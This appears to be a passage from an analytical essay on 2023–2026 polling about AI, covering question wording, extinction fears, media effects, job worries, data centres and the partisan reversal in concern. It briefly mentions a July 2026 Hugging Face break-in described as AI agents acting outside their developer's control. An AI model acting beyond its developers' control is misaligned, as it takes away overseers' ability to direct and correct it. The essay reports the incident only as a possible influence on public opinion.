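Pew found 52% mainly concerned about AI and 9% mainly excited, while Quinnipiac's March poll found 55% expecting more harm and 34% expecting more good. The negative shares are almost the same, but the positive shares differ widely, probably because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% took. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also had a middle answer, and again only 9% chose the positive one. People who are mildly in favour of AI seem to choose the middle answer when it is offered. Pew also asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, so the middle answer may not account for the whole gap.

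A similar problem affects the figures on extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% in September looks like an enormous rise from YouGov's 45% in the spring, but much of that gap probably has nothing to do with changing opinion:

- Some 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split like everyone else, its figure would have been about 54%.
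- YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asks whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and it is easier to be concerned about a threat than about the end itself.
- Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone. Some may feel awkward telling an interviewer that they are not concerned about human survival, or may simply give quicker answers than they would online.

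Some of the remaining gap may be a real increase, since the polls were almost six months apart, but the two figures aren't enough to tell how much.

Changing a question's wording sometimes makes very little difference. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with a description of the open letter calling for a pause, and 60% with both that description and the critics' reply. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Yet YouGov's first poll, a few days earlier, had found 69% support using the same description of the letter. Either the letter's impact was already fading or the question's position in the survey mattered more than its wording.

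Another YouGov question is easy to confuse with the extinction series, and including it would create a small, false dip. In March 2026, 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, the figure for AI was 45%. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should logically worry about technology in general as about AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it resembles the odd result from 2023, when more people worried about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending at all.

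### Britain

The British are also wary of AI. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. In that survey, 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41% were afraid of it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Even so, 43% agreed that they would use AI in future.

These figures don't show whether the British are more worried than Americans. King's College London asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with whatever statement they're given. The survey also offered a neutral answer, which a quarter or more of respondents chose on most items. But British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction as American opinion in autumn 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September, after a week of warnings about the technology.

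### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

The rise in concern has not made AI a leading issue in American politics. AI was not among the top three issues in Gallup's October 2026 survey on the midterm elections, reported by Saad, or among the two most common answers when Gallup asked in February about the country's most important problem. In The Argument's poll from late May and early June, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues.

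AI rose faster than any other issue in the ranking that Gizmodo reported, but an issue that starts near the bottom can rise quickly and still decide very few votes. National rankings may also miss local arguments. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in several major races before the midterms. A voter angry about a data centre might tell a pollster that their concern was electricity prices or the environment.

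The Associated Press poll also found that 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and that few thought either party was better on it. This disapproval could hurt a president if voters used AI to judge his overall performance, which is how priming works, but it may do him very little harm if hardly anyone gives AI much weight.

More people expect AI to have a large effect on society than on their own lives. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought the same about their own life. In both April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 21% of Americans said AI already had a lot of impact on their daily life. Between those two polls, however, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs grew by 14 points.

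## Whether media coverage explains the movement in AI opinion

News coverage of AI and public concern about it both rose sharply in early 2023, so it is tempting to conclude that the coverage caused the concern. The argument runs as follows:

1. Coverage of AI risk surged between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023.
2. Public concern jumped in the same interval.
3. Most people had no other source of information about AI.
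4. People who saw more of the coverage became more concerned than people who saw less.
5. The coverage therefore caused much of the jump.

A good explanation also has to account for the next three years, when Pew's total barely moved but Democrats replaced Republicans as the more worried party.

### Testing the premises

The second premise holds, and the survey dates help narrow down the cause. In mid-December 2022, after the first jump in online news about ChatGPT, Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern was only one percentage point higher than in 2021. ChatGPT's release and the first stories about it evidently didn't worry many people straight away.

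AI coverage certainly grew over the following months. It is less clear how much coverage of AI *risk* grew, because the large studies counting harms in the news combine nearly three years of articles. Warnings about short-term risks increased on Swedish opinion pages from January 2023, but that was a few dozen articles in one country. The first premise is probably true, and researchers could check it by sorting the articles they already have by month.

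The third premise was doubtful by summer 2023. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,488 Swiss adults that July and August. About 45% had tried ChatGPT, just over half had heard of it but never used it, and fewer than 4% had never heard of it. Nearly half of the sample had a university degree, so the share of all Swiss adults who had tried it was probably lower. Still, many people had some experience of their own. The premise is more plausible for extinction, because people can't learn much about that risk from everyday use of a chatbot.

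The fourth premise lacks data. Testing it would have required asking the same people about their news habits and their worries before and after the jump, much as Shehata and Strömbäck did for a Swedish election. Brewer and colleagues had a suitable panel in 2020, but it predated ChatGPT. In that panel, people who followed technology news became slightly more supportive of AI.

Concern about AI rose by similar amounts in every age group between 2022 and 2023, and in both parties between 2021 and 2023. The cause must therefore have reached nearly everyone, which counts against explanations based on messages from one party's leaders or on young people trying chatbots. Heavy news coverage would fit this pattern, but so would anything else that affected the whole country.

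### What surveys of individuals found

Baumann and colleagues had also surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, so they could compare opinion before and after ChatGPT's release. They asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to make seven kinds of decision, including diagnosing a patient, approving a loan and releasing a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of answers calling this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%.

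The share of Swiss news stories that mentioned AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues write that media coverage and public discussion "likely played a major role" in the change in opinion. They suggest that stories about biased or invented answers from chatbots made people more sceptical. But they didn't ask respondents what news they had seen, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't establish causes. Members of the Swiss parliament also raised AI far more often, so on timing alone, political debate could explain the change just as well.

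The change differed by education and gender. University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, but men's fell significantly only for loans. If graduates follow the news more closely, the education result is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts. It could still fit a media effect, because people who knew more about the subject were harder to influence in the New Haven experiments.

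French speakers' acceptance of AI in medicine fell significantly, which widened the gap between them and German speakers. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French- and German-language media may have framed AI differently. This is worth testing because the two groups share a national government but mostly read different newspapers. A researcher would need to code coverage in both languages and check whether it diverged before opinion did.

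Respondents in the Swiss study were told to ignore "unrealistic" systems such as Skynet and to think about AI already in use, so the results provide little evidence about fear of extinction.

In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) did measure media use, and found that it was associated with slightly better opinions of AI. They analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020, which asked whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Among people who chose one or the other, 65% said good.

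People who came across science news more often were only slightly more likely to call AI good. For someone with a 65% chance of calling AI good, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to science news would raise the chance to about 67%, while the same increase in trust in institutions would raise it to about 72%. When each of the 20 economies was analyzed separately, exposure to science news was a significant predictor in only three, while trust was significant in 17.

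*Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) used a survey of 981 people in the United States to compare four explanations of opinion on AI. Trust was the strongest predictor, followed by how people cope with the threat they see in AI, then media use, then knowledge. People who used social media or liberal news media more heavily had more positive opinions, while those with greater scientific literacy had more negative ones.

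The ranking is less informative than it looks. Trust in AI companies is close to being an opinion of AI, so it was likely to predict people's views of AI well. Neither survey can show whether media use shapes opinion or opinion shapes media use, and people who like technology may read more about it. Media coverage may also affect how much people trust AI companies, in which case putting trust and media use in the same statistical model would hide part of the media's effect.

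So the surveys that measured media use don't support the fourth premise, and if anything they suggest the opposite. But the conclusion could be true even if the premise is false. If a subject dominates the news for months, people who never watch the news hear about it from colleagues and relatives, and concern may rise equally among heavy and light news users. Similarly, many of the changes seen in viewers of *The Day After* also appeared in people who hadn't watched it.

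### Why concern stopped rising

If the amount of coverage drives concern, the two should rise and fall together, as Mazur argued. But concern stayed flat after August 2023, though coverage probably varied over that period. OpenAI had largely disappeared from television bulletins by April 2024, and concern did not fall. If coverage grew again afterwards, concern did not rise with it by Pew's measure.

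A defender of the media explanation could reply that the first few months of heavy coverage matter most, because they introduce the subject to people who had never thought about it. Almost everyone in the Swiss sample had heard of ChatGPT by August 2023, so later stories would mostly repeat what people already knew. On this view, concern wouldn't fall when coverage did unless people forgot what they had learned or found out that it was wrong.

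This reply explains the flat total well, but it explains the changes within groups less well. If people had stopped responding to new information, each group's concern should have stayed about the same. Instead, between 2023 and 2026, young adults became more concerned and people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned. Concern also rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans.

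A weaker version of the saturation account is still possible, in which people stopped reacting to the amount of AI news but still reacted to particular stories or to who was telling them. In that version, the volume of coverage no longer explains much. It would need evidence that young people and Democrats saw different coverage from older people and Republicans, and the counts of AI articles don't record who read them.

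Media coverage is therefore most plausible as an explanation for the jump in 2023, when opinion moved the same way in every group soon after AI became daily news. It is much less convincing for the following three years.

### Chatbots, jobs and data centres

If using chatbots had caused the increase in concern, opinion should have kept changing as more people used them. The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's finding that 21% of American workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Pew's measure of concern rose by one point. Annenberg found that heavy users are less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, though they may have become heavy users because they were less worried.

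Direct use of AI is a better explanation than media coverage for the change in young people's opinions. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots and are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. Someone who feels that a chatbot is making them a worse writer can become concerned without seeing any media coverage. People could also take a few years to notice such effects, which would explain why young people's concern rose most after 2024.

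Fear for jobs explains the movement in opinion even better. If it drives general concern about AI, the groups that became most pessimistic about jobs should also have become most concerned overall. Pew asked both questions in August 2024 and June 2026, and McClain and Park report the results by age. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Age | Change in share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
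|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The age groups fall in the same order in both columns. With only four groups, that could be a coincidence, and general unease about AI might cause pessimism about jobs rather than result from it. Fear for jobs also can't fully explain the change among people aged 50 to 64, who became slightly more pessimistic about jobs but much less concerned about AI overall. Still, this is some of the best evidence on why opinion moved after 2024.

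Job cuts may have caused the fear of AI originally, and media coverage may have spread it. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in one day in April 2026 and cited their investment in AI. The Next Web counted more than 96,000 job cuts in the technology sector so far that year. Those cuts affected a small fraction of American workers, so most people who worry about them must have heard about them from someone else, often through the news.

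The backlash against data centres came too late to explain the jump in 2023, but it may have affected opinion since then, particularly through politicians. Weigel (2026) writes in *The year tech started losing* that the backlash has turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI sceptics who warn that communities are losing control over their own affairs. If data centres were driving opinion on AI in general, concern should have risen in both parties, and most near planned sites.

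Annenberg's panel suggests that opposition to data centres can grow without affecting wider opinion of AI. Between early 2026 and that summer, its members grew more opposed to local data centres, but their expectations of whether AI would harm the country did not detectably change. Their complaints may have been about power bills, noise and land, which would apply to any large industrial building. The surveys were only a few months apart, though, so the opposition could still spread to AI itself. The backlash against data centres is also bipartisan, so it can't easily explain why the parties moved apart.

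### Real incidents

A dangerous incident should produce a sudden change in opinion, mostly among people who heard about it and on questions closely related to it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the clearest recent example of AI agents acting outside their developer's control. It can't explain any of the changes in Pew's series, which ended on 28 June.

In polls taken after the break-in, fear of extinction had probably risen by September, while views on AI in daily life had barely moved. This pattern is suggestive, because an incident involving loss of control might well produce it.

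But several other warnings about AI appeared before the September polls, and a comparison with 2023 can't isolate the effect of one event in July. A good test would ask the same question in June and August 2026, and also ask whether respondents had heard of the break-in. Many people hadn't heard of it. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups learned of it from the researchers, and only then took the danger more seriously.

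That result also shows why incidents and coverage aren't competing explanations. Nobody outside a few companies witnessed the break-in, so it could affect public opinion only through reports, and it affected few people where those reports didn't reach. The media's own contribution is the difference between the coverage an incident got and the coverage other editors might have given it. StarLink and the British potato research gave a rough comparison of that kind for GM food, but there is no equivalent yet for AI.

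### How the parties changed places

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Anderson and Bishop (2025) found in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that this gap had closed by June 2025. Roser's figures for 2026 show that Democrats were more worried. The table shows the share of each party more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

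| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | About 46% | Republicans ahead by about 15 points |
| July–August 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans ahead by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Level |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats ahead by 7 points |

(The Republican figure for 2021 adds Tech Brew's approximate lead to the Democratic figure. The one for 2023 adds back the nine-point fall that Anderson and Bishop report.)

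Partisan news outlets are one possible cause of the movement in opinion. If they were responsible, concern should have fallen most among Republicans who watch Fox News and risen most among Democrats who watch MSNBC. Pollsters don't seem to have published that comparison. Counts of news content offer little support for this explanation, since right-leaning outlets were slightly more likely than left-leaning ones to mention existential risk. But those counts end in October 2024, and the tone of either side's coverage may have changed since then.

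The change of president in January 2025 could also explain the movement, because people tend to worry less about what happens under a government they support. The answers to Pew's questions about trust fit this explanation very well. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in two groups.

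| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

The shift in the first row is what one would expect when a different party takes the White House, and it needn't involve any new opinion about AI. In the second row, the parties went from agreeing about companies to a gap of 12 points, which is harder to explain this way because control of the companies didn't change.

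Control of the White House does not seem to be enough to explain the reversal, because Democrats apparently weren't the more worried party during President Trump's first term. Rice and Wu cite a representative American survey from early 2020 in which liberals supported AI more than conservatives did. The reversal may have happened because Trump had become known for promoting AI by 2025. He signed executive orders on AI at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025, and that December Fortune (2025) described him as ready to "pull out all the stops" for AI.

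Partisan gaps in company reputations suggest that people don't judge AI companies by their products alone. In a poll by Axios and Harris that ranks companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The exception was Anthropic, which had a gap of only 1 point. It was in a public fight with Trump, who had ordered federal agencies earlier in the year to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

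The test is flawed because Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so its gap might have been narrow all along. The same poll also shows the risk of relying on people's memory of how their views have changed. In it, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, although Pew found Democrats growing more concerned.

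The timing also doesn't fit the idea that voters simply followed their leaders. Republican concern fell nine points between August 2023 and June 2025, but Trump was in office for only the last five of those 22 months. It fell just one more point in the following year, when he was promoting AI hard. By then, though, Republicans were hearing mixed messages. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes prominent Trump supporters who saw unrestrained AI as a threat to his promised "golden age".

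Democrats had even less guidance to follow. *Wedge Issues*, an opinion piece in The New Republic, complains that recent reports from centrist groups advising the party didn't mention AI or data centres at all. Yet Democratic concern rose by another five points between June 2025 and June 2026. This looks like the backlash Merkley and Stecula described for climate change, in which voters reject a position because the opposing party's leader holds it, but with the parties reversed. But Democratic concern had been rising since 2021, so a backlash against Trump could explain only the later part of the increase.

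Differences in the jobs people hold may also have contributed. *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup's surveys of workers, found that Democrats are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25% of Republicans, a gap that disappears after controlling for education. If people have come to see AI as a threat to office work, Democrats have had more reason to become worried. College graduates were the most worried about losing jobs to AI in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that da Costa describes in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*.

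This explanation doesn't depend on leaders or television channels. It predicts that Democrats and Republicans in the same kind of job should have changed their views about equally, which a pollster could check. It doesn't explain why Republican concern fell, since AI hardly became less of a threat to Republicans' jobs after 2023.

Signals linked to the president seem the most likely main cause of the divergence since 2023, and concern about jobs seems to have added to it among Democrats. If so, the media mainly relayed those signals, as Brulle and colleagues concluded about climate coverage. Partisan channels might have strengthened the signals, but it is impossible to tell by how much without data on who watched what.

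The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in September 2026. This 22-point gap is three times the one Pew found in June. The parties may have moved further apart over the summer, or a question about how fast AI is developing in the United States may remind people of the president more than Pew's question did. In the same poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

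Party signals also leave much of AI's unpopularity unexplained, because most independents dislike AI even though they have no party leader to follow. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats.
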